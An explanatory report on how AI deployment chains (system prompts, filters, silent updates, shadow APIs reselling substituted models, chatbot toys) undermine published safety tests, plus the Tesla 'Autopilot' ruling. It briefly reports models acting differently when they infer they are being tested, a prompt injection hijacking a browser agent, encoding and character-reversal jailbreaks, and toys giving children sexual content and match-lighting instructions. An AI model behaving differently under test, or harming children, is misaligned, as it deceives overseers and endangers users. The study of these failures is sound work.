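System prompts, the hidden instructions that the developer and integrator each write, change a product without changing the model. As the experiments with demographic groups showed, moving a fact into the system prompt can make a model's answers more biased. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) focuses more on how prompts combine with the rest of the system. In its invented example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The software looks up the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a third-party service classifies the case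 as a crisis, a model writes a reply to match, and the company ends up with a formal report on file. Each component might have passed its own test. The example shows how such a failure could happen, but not how often it does.

Filters are separate programs that check what goes into a model or comes out of it. Larkfield has one, and the host and the app's maker may each add another. Some filters work from the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues shifted those numbers by about one degree of rotation to imitate a model update. Before the shift, their filter had an 85% chance of rating a random harmful text as worse than a random harmless one. Afterwards the chance was 50%, no better than chance. The filter's average confidence fell by only 14%, and it was highly confident in 72% of its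 mistakes, so a company monitoring its confidence would have had little warning. The shift was artificial, and a filter that works directly from the text wouldn't fail in this way.

Filters also have their own update schedule. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (2025) describes a platform that runs several versions of a filter at once and sends each customer's requests to one of them, so that engineers can release updates without disrupting customers. As a result, two customers of the same service can have different versions of the filter on the same day.

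The integrator usually chooses which tools to connect, such as a search engine or a medicines database. An AI agent may also pick its own tool halfway through a task, as Neumann and Singh point out, and then nobody can list in advance everything a test should cover. The prompt injection that hijacked Perplexity's Comet browser came through a tool of this kind. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that language models often fail to behave safely once they have tools for looking things up.

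Finally, the same model name may not always lead to the same model. According to Cai and colleagues, a host under heavy load may send some requests to a different variant. Developers also reuse names for new releases. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) tracked "deepseek-chat", a name that customers of the Chinese developer DeepSeek put in their software to select a model. Over nineteen months, the name referred to ten documented releases in turn. DeepSeek published notes on each, but an app could have gone through all ten without its maker changing the code. Anthropic and Google also offer names that switch to newer models, and they say so in their documentation.

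An update may well improve safety, but somebody has to check. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a fixed set of questions and a fresh one. It also proposes measuring the share of requests for which the outcome, such as an answer or a refusal, differs between the old and new versions. Suppose Larkfield's October model also refuses in 490 of the 500 conversations, but its ten failures are in different conversations from those in March. The refusal rate is still 98%, but 20 of the 500 outcomes (4%) have changed, and the October model gives a dose in ten conversations where the March model refused. The measure would miss a reply that was correct in March and wrong in October, because both count as answers, so *RADE* also calls for checking correctness.

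Some systems learn from the people who use them. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how training and use then become one continuous process, which leaves no finished version to test. Even an unaltered system may not behave as it did in testing. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains that testers often choose prompts because they are likely to cause failures, so the prompts aren't typical of what people type, and that models sometimes infer they are being tested and act differently.

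### Matching a test report to a running system

To find out whether Larkfield's March results still apply, the care home would need a chain of custody, a checkable link from a published safety test to the exact system that now answers users. In a study published in August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall looked for one at nine developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven hosts, including Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI and the smaller company Replicate.

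The researchers scored each developer on 29 questions, using only what an outsider could find in its documents, contract terms and API responses. Most were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a customer can choose an exact model version that will not change without notice. Others were worth up to three points, such as how much notice the developer gives before it retires a model. The maximum was 37 points, adjusted for companies that have no chatbot of their own. One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores. When all nine developers scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

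The mean developer score was 16.4 points, or 44.4% of the maximum. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8, though Meta's API was partly closed to outsiders during the study. These scores measure disclosure and say nothing directly about safety. A developer could score zero and never alter its models, or score highly and alter them every week with full notes. The answers to individual questions are more useful than the totals:

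| What an outsider can find | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
| A documented way to stay on one exact version | 5 |
| Contract terms that allow independent benchmarking | 3 |
| A list of which version each general name currently means | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1, in part |
| A way to match an API response to a safety report | 0 |
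| A usage policy tied to a particular model version | 0 |

None of the nine developers fully documented the link between the system it tested and the one users get, although most publish a good deal of testing. OpenAI's forty-page system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking". API customers can choose a dated version, gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't specify which dated version produced the results.

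Anthropic came closest to showing that users get the system it tested. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released version, although some figures for dangerous abilities are the highest that any of several internal versions reached, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the highest figure is cautious, but those figures may not describe the model on sale. Customers also have to take the company's word for which model is running, because the developer supplies the model name that an API returns, and no public mechanism lets an outsider check the weights, system prompt and filters behind it.

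Abraham and Bucknall found several cases in which the same model name meant different things on different hosts. Azure filters content for GPT-5 by default, but OpenAI's own API does not. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while Amazon listed it until September, 143 days later. Together AI is the only one of the hosts that publishes how many bits it uses to store each model's weights.

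Replicate, another host, shows that a better link is technically possible. It identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code calculated from the files, so any change to the files produces a different code. Someone who records the code during a test can later check that the same files are still in use. Replicate's example doesn't contradict Abraham and Bucknall's main result, because they applied their full chain-of-custody test only to the nine developers.

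Outsiders could partly make up for the missing documents by testing the running system themselves, but developers' contracts restrict this. Cohere had the highest percentage score for disclosure, yet its terms forbid benchmarking outright. Five other developers ban the use of their models for competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall consider broad enough to cover some benchmarking. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

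The study shows that outsiders can't rule out silent updates, but it doesn't measure how often they happen. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026), an audit presented at ICML, reviewed the documentation of seven developers and six hosts and found that none of the 13 met its chain-of-custody standard. Companies did not consistently state which version they had tested, which version was now running, or what change in behaviour would lead to new tests. Both studies relied on public documents, so neither would have found careful records that companies keep private.

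The ICML team also ran four small experiments on working systems. The first looked at replies that steer a risky request towards something safe without refusing it, which a test that counts only refusals could misclassify. The second compared the same DeepSeek V3 model across different services. The third compared languages within one deployment, and the fourth repeated identical requests for 30 days with the settings fixed to minimise random variation. Behaviour varied with the type of response, the service, the language and the date. Without a link to a specific tested version, the team couldn't tell which component had caused the variation. The system could therefore treat a Polish-speaking resident of the care home differently from an English-speaking one, even if nothing had changed since March.

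### Models under a false name

The app's maker might also buy its access to Larkfield 2 through a shadow API, an unofficial service that sells access to a named model without documenting where the answers come from. Customers use these services because official access can be expensive and because OpenAI and others block customers in some countries, including China. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic audit of shadow APIs.

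The researchers started with papers accepted at two large research conferences in 2024 and examined the 2,113 with published code. Of these projects, 92 used a language model through an API, and 21 of the 92 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the shadow APIs' web addresses, which led them to more projects and addresses, and repeated this until they found nothing new. They identified 17 services used in 187 academic papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 have since shut down.

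Between September and December 2025 the team tested three popular services (A, E and H). Each offered the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, making 24 endpoints. To identify the model behind each one, the team used a fingerprinting tool, which sends a set of chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model, but much less closely than the official API did.

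The mismatches varied in seriousness. Four endpoints matched a small open model from another company. For example, service H offered OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but its answers resembled those of Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Two endpoints offered DeepSeek's reasoning model but matched its ordinary chat model. The other five matched a close relative of the advertised model, which in four cases was larger or newer. Customers don't always benefit from getting a larger or newer model. Service A's answers matched Gemini-2.5-flash when it offered Gemini-2.0-flash, but it charged about seven times the official price for Gemini-2.0-flash.

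When the team tested the tool on endpoints whose true model they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of those that served the advertised model. At that rate, it would flag fewer than one of 24 such endpoints on average, so chance doesn't explain the eleven it flagged. The tool may still name the wrong substitute. It matched two endpoints sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model, but they scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on a competition mathematics test. A model that small would probably have done far worse, so the endpoints may have been running a stronger model that the tool couldn't identify.

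The worst drop in quality came from endpoints that had passed the fingerprint check. On questions from US medical licensing exams, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through all three shadow APIs. In one question, a patient in labour with major bleeding asks to be transferred from a hospital that isn't equipped for high-risk pregnancies. The official API returned the right answer in all three runs, while each shadow API returned the same wrong answer every time. The model also scored 40 to 43 points lower through the shadow APIs on a test of legal reasoning.

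Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services ran the real Gemini model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to save money. That would leave its fingerprint unchanged but make its answers to hard questions much worse. The fall to 37% isn't typical of shadow APIs, since the other two models in the medical and legal tests lost much less accuracy. But a care home whose app used one of these Gemini endpoints would have the model it was promised and still get wrong answers to most exam-style questions.

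The shadow APIs' replies scored as more harmful than the official ones in some tests and less harmful in others. The team sent harmful requests to three of the models, disguised in four ways that are known to get past refusals, and a judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1. When the requests to GPT-5-mini were encoded as strings of letters and digits, service A's replies scored 0.04 against the official 0.02, and 0.05 against 0.01 on a second set of requests, though all these scores are close to zero. The largest absolute gap was in the other direction. Against an attack that reverses the characters in a sentence, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the shadow APIs. A researcher who tested it through one of them would have reported the model as considerably safer than it is.

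Zhang and colleagues also describe the limits of fingerprinting. A match with another model is evidence of substitution, but it is probabilistic and doesn't show that the seller meant to deceive anyone. The method can't show whether a substitute is a compressed, retrained or older version of the advertised model, and it may miss hidden changes such as cutting long questions short. A close enough imitation could also pass as the original. Passing therefore means only that the test found no evidence of substitution at the time, and a service can switch models the next day. The team applies its results about model identity only to the three services it tested, not to the other 14.

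Its evidence also comes from academic projects, so it doesn't show how many commercial apps use shadow APIs. But research papers are one source of the safety claims passed down to users. If a paper reports how easily a named model gives harmful answers, but the researchers used a shadow API, the claim may be about a different system from the start.

### Does safety belong to the model at all?

Suppose nobody alters Larkfield 2 after its tests and everyone can verify that. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that testing the model would still leave most questions about safety unanswered. Its main example is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks people into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, with the malicious content on the web page behind the link. A model that writes the email never sees that page. It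 could avoid helping phishers only by refusing to write emails, which would also stop everyone else from using it for email.

In the care home, a visitor who asks how much of a heart medicine would be fatal might type the same words as a nurse checking a dangerous prescription. The model has no information about who is using the tablet. The home's staff know, or could find out, and they can also lock the tablet away. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to be outside the model. They compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can misuse.

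Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. The essay doesn't cover over-reliance on bad medical or legal advice, where they think studying the model does make sense. They also accept that some content, such as child sexual abuse material, is harmful whoever asks for it, and that developers should therefore train models to refuse to produce it.

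Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that safeguards sometimes belong in the model and sometimes in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements for either side don't help. The case for the model side is strongest for things a model can't do. If a model doesn't know how to make a pathogen more dangerous, it can't explain this to anyone, whatever the system prompt contains and even if a host has removed the filter. A refusal is different because the model still has the knowledge and has only learned not to share it.

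For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after removing documents about biology that could help someone develop a weapon. They flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of keywords, and in one version a classifier then decided which of those to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training and did not harm the models' general abilities. When the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on relevant texts, the models resisted up to 10,000 training steps, over ten times as many as with the best existing safeguards added after training. By comparison, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can erode a model's ability to refuse.

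But the filtered models can still use the missing knowledge if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the models did well when given the abstract of the relevant paper with each question. In a finished product, a search tool could supply such text. An additional safeguard helped the models resist questions of this kind, but no model withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The team notes that someone with a search tool could also read the paper without the model's help, which limits how much harm the model adds.

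The results are also limited because the models were small, the questions were multiple-choice, and the knowledge was a harmless stand-in for the dangerous kind. Filtering also doesn't seem to stop tendencies such as producing toxic text, because a model doesn't need precise facts for that. So a claim that a model lacks some specific knowledge can remain true after considerable tampering downstream, but a claim about how it tends to behave may not hold after routine fine-tuning.

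*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now say their most powerful models might have dangerous abilities related to biological weapons. The companies no longer make the sturdier claim that these models lack such abilities. Instead, they rely on classifiers to block harmful answers and on security to prevent theft of the weights. This kind of safety depends on the whole system, and it holds only where the classifiers are running.

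Larkfield's claim about doses is also about behaviour, since the model has learned the doses but refuses to give them. Even if Larkfield left dosing information out of the training data, Nurse Nell answers questions about medicines, so its maker would probably connect it to a medicines database that includes doses.

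## What happened when chatbots made for adults were sold in toys?

Talking toys are a real example of the whole deployment chain, and companies at nearly every link have made public statements about children. OpenAI bars children under 13 from ChatGPT. Toy makers have put its models into stuffed animals for much younger children, and parents have bought these toys through online marketplaces. Consumer groups bought some of them too and talked to them, so outsiders can compare the developer's age limit with the toys' responses.

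A typical AI toy has a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection. It sends the child's words to a language model on a company's server and plays back the reply. The toy maker writes the standing instructions that make the model talk like the toy's character, and may add filters. Parents can't see the model, instructions or filters, and the companies can change them after the sale.

### From an age limit to a teddy bear

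OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their chatbots, and Anthropic sets the minimum age at 18, according to Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. These limits apply to the companies' own chatbots. Businesses that pay to build on a model are under different terms, and OpenAI's terms allow products for children. According to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, OpenAI says these businesses must obtain parental consent and follow child-protection laws, including, where it applies, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, an American law on children's data. OpenAI also holds the businesses responsible for keeping age-inappropriate content away from minors.

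The age limit and the business terms don't necessarily conflict. ChatGPT is a general chatbot, and a toy maker could add enough safeguards to make a product that suits children better, just as Nurse Nell's maker could block doses and then make a stronger claim than Larkfield. But the safeguards have to work, and under these terms the toy maker decides whether they do.

One such toy maker, FoloToy of Singapore, sold a bear called Kumma for $99. The bear ran on OpenAI's models, and its product page advertised "friendly chats and deep conversations to stimulate curiosity and learning", according to Progressive Charlestown (2025). A parent would not learn from that page that OpenAI kept young children off its own chatbot.

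In 2025, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four AI toys: Kumma, Curio's Grok (a toy rocket), Little Learners' Robot MINI and the Miko 3 robot. Its annual toy-safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross et al., 2025), found that companies were marketing such toys for ages 3 to 12 while relying largely on the technology behind adult chatbots. Some makers had clearly added safeguards, but these varied in how well they worked and sometimes failed completely. Kumma did worst. It discussed sexual topics in detail, in some cases for more than ten minutes according to The National (2025), and explained where to find knives and how to light a match.

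The testers were adults trying to make the toys fail, and few small children would steer a conversation the same way. This difference matters less for Kumma, because the bear introduced sexual ideas that the testers had not mentioned. A child who brought up the subject by accident could have heard much more than they asked about.

OpenAI announced that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, as OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reported. FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys, ran an internal safety audit, changed Kumma and later resumed sales. The case also affected Mattel, a much larger company that had announced a partnership with OpenAI earlier that year. The National reported in December that Mattel had delayed its plans for an OpenAI toy.

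PIRG published more tests that December. In one exchange Kumma defined a sexual term, and in another it explained how to light a match after saying that matches are for grown-ups. Ars Technica pointed out that the explanation covered only how to light one, not the science. Kumma's remark was the kind of restriction a developer might put in a usage policy, but it could do little to protect a child who was alone when the toy gave the instructions.

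### What developers asked a would-be toy maker

PIRG then tested how companies sign up to use a model, a step that comes before any toy exists. Its researchers applied for developer access at five companies and recorded what each one asked. The group's president, Park (2026), cites the resulting report as *How AI models not for kids are ending up in toys*, dated 2 March 2026.

When the researchers applied for access to the models, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for basic details such as an email address and a credit card number, but asked no substantive questions about the researchers' plans. Only Anthropic asked how they meant to use its models and whether their product was for minors. The researchers then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes.

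In 2023, Cobbe and colleagues described the same lack of checks at cloud hosts, but PIRG showed it for a product whose users are children. PIRG's test covers only the sign-up. OpenAI told PIRG that it runs classifiers on the use of its models and takes action against developers who break its rules, and a 15-minute experiment that no child used is little evidence of how well those measures work. Anthropic's questions may not stop much, since an applicant can lie. But they give a company a record of who claimed to be building for children, which R.J. Cross, a co-author of the PIRG report, said she would want at the very least if she ran an AI company.

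Without such a record, a model developer may learn about a toy only after a consumer group or a journalist finds it. Google forbids developers to use its AI in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five AI toys online whose sellers claimed to use Google's Gemini models. Either the sellers were breaking Google's rule or they were falsely claiming to use Gemini, and a parent has no way to tell which.

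Months after the suspension, FoloToy still claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access remained revoked. Landymore considers several explanations. FoloToy may have been lying. It may have opened a new account under another name, which the sign-up test suggests would have been easy. Or it may have used one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download, in which case the name GPT-5.1 was still wrong. It could also have bought access through an intermediary, as customers of shadow APIs do. OpenAI did not clarify the matter, so the public does not know which model the toys were using.

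The dispute also shows how much sellers value a model's name. FoloToy lost its access because its toy broke OpenAI's rules, but it kept using OpenAI's model as a selling point. Anyone who took "GPT-5.1" as a sign of quality would have had no hint of that history.

Park concludes that AI companies should not be able to "outsource" child safety to toy companies that the public knows nothing about. The case for letting them is that a toy maker knows its product and customers better than a model developer can, and can add safeguards suited to a four-year-old. Both sides could accept having the developer check the finished toy before it goes on sale. PIRG has asked for something close to this, urging toy makers to let outside researchers test their products before release and to disclose which models they use.

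### How often the toys fail

The most quoted figure on AI toys comes from Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated 27% of the toys' outputs in its tests as unsuitable for children. These included material on self-harm, drugs and other mature topics, risky advice, and unsafe role-play.

The researchers tested Grem (made by Curio), Bondu and Miko 3, three toys that were popular at the time. They set up child accounts with ages from 6 to 13 and spoke to the toys, sometimes asking specific questions to see how a toy handled a particular situation and sometimes in free play. They judged the answers against the organisation's own rubric for age-appropriateness. Grem and Bondu supply written transcripts, while for Miko 3 the team worked from recordings.

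The 27% figure depends on the mix of questions in the test, so it isn't the chance that a toy's next reply to a child will be unsuitable. Suppose half the outputs came from scripted questions on sensitive topics and all the failures were among them. The toys would then have failed on 54% of the sensitive questions and none of the others, and a child who mostly asked for jokes and animal noises would rarely hear anything unsuitable. The assessment doesn't give separate figures for scripted questions and free play, so readers can't tell whether the failures were concentrated in the scripted questions.

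Common Sense Media compares its 27% result with a poll in which only 4% of parents whose children use AI toys said the toy had said something inappropriate, and concludes that the actual rate is much higher. The 4% is probably too low, since 33% of those parents were unsure. But it is a share of families, while the 27% is a share of replies, a difference like the one between errors per answer and errors per statement for the legal tools. If every toy gave one bad answer in a thousand, most families might eventually have something to report, although only 0.1% of replies would be bad.

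The test shows that child-focused toys with safeguards still fail when someone presses them. All three toys had safeguards for sensitive topics, and they generally recognised and rejected openly stated stereotypes. Common Sense Media attributes the failures to companies training the models on adult material and adding child-safety layers afterwards, which leaves gaps. That is plausible, but the test did not compare any toy of this kind with one built on a model trained for children. The organisation recommends no AI toys for children of 5 and under, and caution from 6 to 12. It accepts that a better-designed toy could in theory be good for children.

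PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its November 2026 report, and two of them gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous household items, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). They were the $120 GoLabs AI Panda and Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as 3. The bunny had also failed the year before, and an Alilo spokesperson told NBC News after those tests that the company was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review". PIRG concluded that whatever Alilo changed had not been enough.

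The safeguards on both toys became less reliable as the conversation went on. A likely reason is that a language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, and the toy maker's instructions become a smaller share of that text as the conversation grows. A toy maker that tests with single questions, or a parent who tries the toy for two minutes, would therefore see the safeguards when they are most reliable.

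Kumma now passed, cutting off inappropriate conversations, including long ones. This is the best evidence that suspending a customer can work. But within the same few weeks FoloToy had also lost sales, attracted bad publicity worldwide and audited its own product, and it may have switched to a different model, so it's impossible to say which of these made the difference. Alilo's case, though only one toy, suggests that bad publicity and a promised review aren't enough by themselves.

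Kumma's pass has limits too. If PIRG's testers had held 30 long conversations without a failure, they could conclude only, by the rule from the hospital-summary case, that the bear fails in fewer than about one in ten. And since a company can replace the model behind a toy overnight, the result from autumn 2026 may not hold for a Kumma that a child receives at Christmas.

In the same tests, PIRG also found a false safety claim that had nothing to do with the language model or its developer. Ropet, which makes a robotic pet called Kamomo, claims that its Minor Mode stops the toy from taking new photos, but the toy photographed a researcher unexpectedly, including with Minor Mode on. The claim was about Ropet's own camera, and a simple check by the company should have caught the error.

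### Two ages on one listing

Suspending FoloToy did not affect other companies' toys. In March 2026 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the FTC that a search for "AI toys" on Amazon returned more than 2,000 results. They urged the agency to act against any company making unfair or deceptive claims, and complained that sellers often advertise educational benefits without evidence. The search count presumably includes duplicates and toys with no chatbot. A coalition of more than 155 child-advocacy groups and experts looked more closely that autumn and found over 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site and nearly 30 on its British site.

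The coalition wrote to Amazon and eBay on 23 November. Its main findings are in *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition* (Verghese, 2026), a press release from the children's advocacy group Fairplay. Many of the listings had "for kids 3+" in the title but age settings of 16 to 18. Little-known outside vendors sold most of the toys. Some listings advertised that a toy could copy a family member's voice or track a child's "emotional growth".

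A seller might enter a higher age to avoid a marketplace's checks on children's products, or might fill in the form carelessly. Whatever the reason, parents searching for a present for a small child see the age in the title, while the seller can point to the age in the setting if someone complains, much as Nurse Nell's maker could point to a clause in its terms of service. Common Sense Media found the same mismatch in the toys' advertising, which showed some toys labeled 13+ with children aged 3 to 8.

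One seller listed a plush bunny for ages 3 and up, though it could connect to ChatGPT, whose terms require users to be at least 13. When Alliance 4 Children, a British group, tested it, the bunny gave a dangerously wrong answer about a child's consent to touching. Amazon removed the listing. According to the group, the toy was back within 48 hours under a different seller, and Amazon then removed that listing too. Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026) gives this account, based on a story in the Guardian.

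The bunny's return shows a weakness that marketplaces share with developers. OpenAI closed an account and Amazon removed a listing, but in both cases the product could come back under another name. A marketplace is still better placed than a developer to stop a toy, because it can look at the product and its price, pictures and age label, while the developer mostly sees the text sent to its servers.

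Amazon and eBay first replied to the letter in general terms, without addressing the contradictory ages. Amazon told the Guardian that it requires outside sellers to comply with the law and supports industry efforts on safeguards. eBay said that it continually evaluates its policies and works with regulators.

By then, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had withdrawn the toys that PIRG had flagged, according to Belsky (2026), in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. Amazon went on to remove most of the chatbot toys aimed at children by 2 December, according to Fairplay. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reports from Fairplay's list that the removals included products from Miko, Curio, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo and Contixo. Contixo's plush cat had given NBC News graphic accounts of historical atrocities. AI companions for adults stayed on sale,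 and Fairplay noted that Amazon had missed a few children's toys.

Amazon also now requires brands to get approval before they sell AI toys and to meet extra safety and privacy requirements. EconoTimes' *Amazon Tightens AI Toy Rules After Child-Safety Investigations* (2026) describes the policy as a response to the investigations. The check now comes before the sale, as PIRG and the coalition wanted. Amazon has not explained how it will decide whom to approve, and Fairplay has asked it to make the process public and to involve experts in child development. eBay had not followed by 2 December, according to Tangermann's *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (2026), so toys removed from Amazon can still be sold elsewhere.

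### What the law adds

Toy safety rules in the United States are strict, but they cover physical hazards. For example, a children's toy may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead, a limit that a laboratory can test and the federal regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, can enforce. The commission issued 498 violation notices for toys in the first half of 2025, for faults such as lead, banned chemicals and choking hazards. No equivalent limit exists on what a toy may talk about, and a laboratory would struggle to test for one because the toy's answers differ each time and its model may change after the test.

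From January 2027, California prohibits toys with companion chatbots for children under 16, according to Verghese. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* reports that the ban on sales lasts four years. Members of Congress have introduced a bill for a nationwide ban on AI chatbots in children's toys. Public Citizen's *AI is not a Toy* includes a model state bill that would prohibit all AI toys. In Britain, the House of Lords discussed the issue in October 2026, and the government has consulted on toy safety and the duties of online marketplaces.

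With a ban, regulators don't have to judge conversations. But a ban also removes the toys that work, and Kumma's makers could fairly complain that California treats their repaired bear the same as Alilo's bunny. Supporters can answer that nobody has shown any of these toys to be safe over the years a child might use one, and that a four-year ban would give researchers time to find out whether they are.

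California's age limit may be hard to apply. Many of the Amazon listings had age settings of 16 to 18, just above the limit, but "for kids 3+" in the title. Those toys could stay on sale if officials go by the age a seller enters, but would be illegal if officials go by the marketing. The coalition asked Amazon and eBay for a test that covers any chatbot toy "marketed to, or likely to be used by, children under 16", regardless of its label.

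## What did the disputes over the name "Autopilot" decide?

Tesla sold driver-assistance systems as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", but warned drivers in the manual and on its website that they had to supervise the car at all times. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, had to decide whether the warnings were enough to correct the impression the names gave.

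### What the system did and what Tesla called it

SAE International, a standards body for engineers, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Level 2 is driver assistance, and the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, but a person must take over when the system alerts them. A Level 4 car needs no human backup within set limits, such as one city, and a Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person can. The Tesla systems in this dispute were all Level 2.

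Tesla had used the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2016. The Full Self-Driving package included the Autopilot features and added steering on city streets and responses to traffic lights and stop signs.

The California DMV's *In the Matter of the Accusation Against Tesla Inc* (2022) quotes Tesla's website, which described a system designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Owners would only have to "get in and tell your car where to go", and the car would drop them at the entrance and park itself. A disclaimer on the site said the "currently enabled" features needed active supervision and did not make the car autonomous.

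Both statements could be literally true if the disclaimer described the car at the time and the advertisement described what it would later become. But a buyer would have had to notice the word "currently" to work that out.

### The California case

The DMV began investigating in 2021 and filed formal accusations against Tesla's dealer and manufacturer licences in July 2022. (Its later press releases date the accusations to November 2023, probably because it revised them then.) It cited the website's wording on five dates between May 2021 and July 2022. The DMV argued that the labels told buyers the car would drive itself. It said the disclaimer could not fix this because it contradicted the label, which made the disclaimer misleading too.

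Tesla replied in December 2023 that the DMV had known about both names since the company first used them and had done nothing, so Tesla had relied on the agency's "implicit approval". Tesla also said that the DMV was violating the company's First Amendment right to free speech (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations*, 2023).

The free-speech argument still required the judge to decide whether the names misled people, because American courts give advertising less protection than political speech and give misleading advertising none. The argument about long use has more merit as a complaint about fairness, because a regulator that ignores a name for seven years lets a company build a brand on it. But the buyers who read the name in those years weren't responsible for the DMV's silence, and it's hard to see why they should lose protection because of it.

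In June 2024 an administrative law judge refused to dismiss the California DMV's false advertising case against Tesla but did not yet decide who was right, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). Such judges hear evidence from both sides when an agency wants to discipline a licence holder, in a process less formal than a trial. Judge Juliet Cox heard the case on 21–25 July 2025, and Tesla's lawyer told her that the company's communications had been clear and consistent.

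Cox issued her proposed decision on 20 November. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* quotes her reasoning, which was different for each name.

She found that a reasonable person could believe that a car on Autopilot doesn't need the driver's constant, undivided attention, though she did not find the name unambiguously false. Tesla had long said that the word referred to aircraft systems, which do much of the flying but still need a pilot, and that is a fair description of Level 2. In her view, the name followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead customers while keeping some ability to deny it.

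On this reasoning, a seller can't defend a name just by showing that it is accurate in one sense. LexisNexis's phrase "hallucination-free linked legal citations" is also true if read narrowly, but nobody has tested it under the same law, and lawyers might count as a more expert audience than car buyers.

Cox found the name "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name to mean that the car fully drives itself. It also said that the sentence about trips with no action by the driver described future plans, but Cox pointed out that Tesla had written it in the present tense. She also considered surveys in which people who had seen Tesla's claims said whether they thought the car could drive itself.

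Cox proposed suspending both licences for 30 days. Tesla called this "draconian". Its factory in Fremont builds around half a million vehicles a year and employs about 20,000 people. Cox saw no reason to believe the company would stop without the threat.

On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted her findings but reduced the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence and gave the company 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" before the DMV would suspend its dealer licence. Tesla could either stop using the word for any system below Level 3 or improve the system to Level 3 or higher. Either way, it had to file a statement with enough detail for the DMV to check (The Deep Dive, *Tesla Can Still Sell In California… For Now*).

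The California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (17 February 2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state and would keep its licences.

Within about a week, Tesla asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the ruling it had just complied with, according to Konnath (2026) in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*. Tesla argues that the DMV offered no evidence that any California customer was actually confused, and that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing repeated warnings, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

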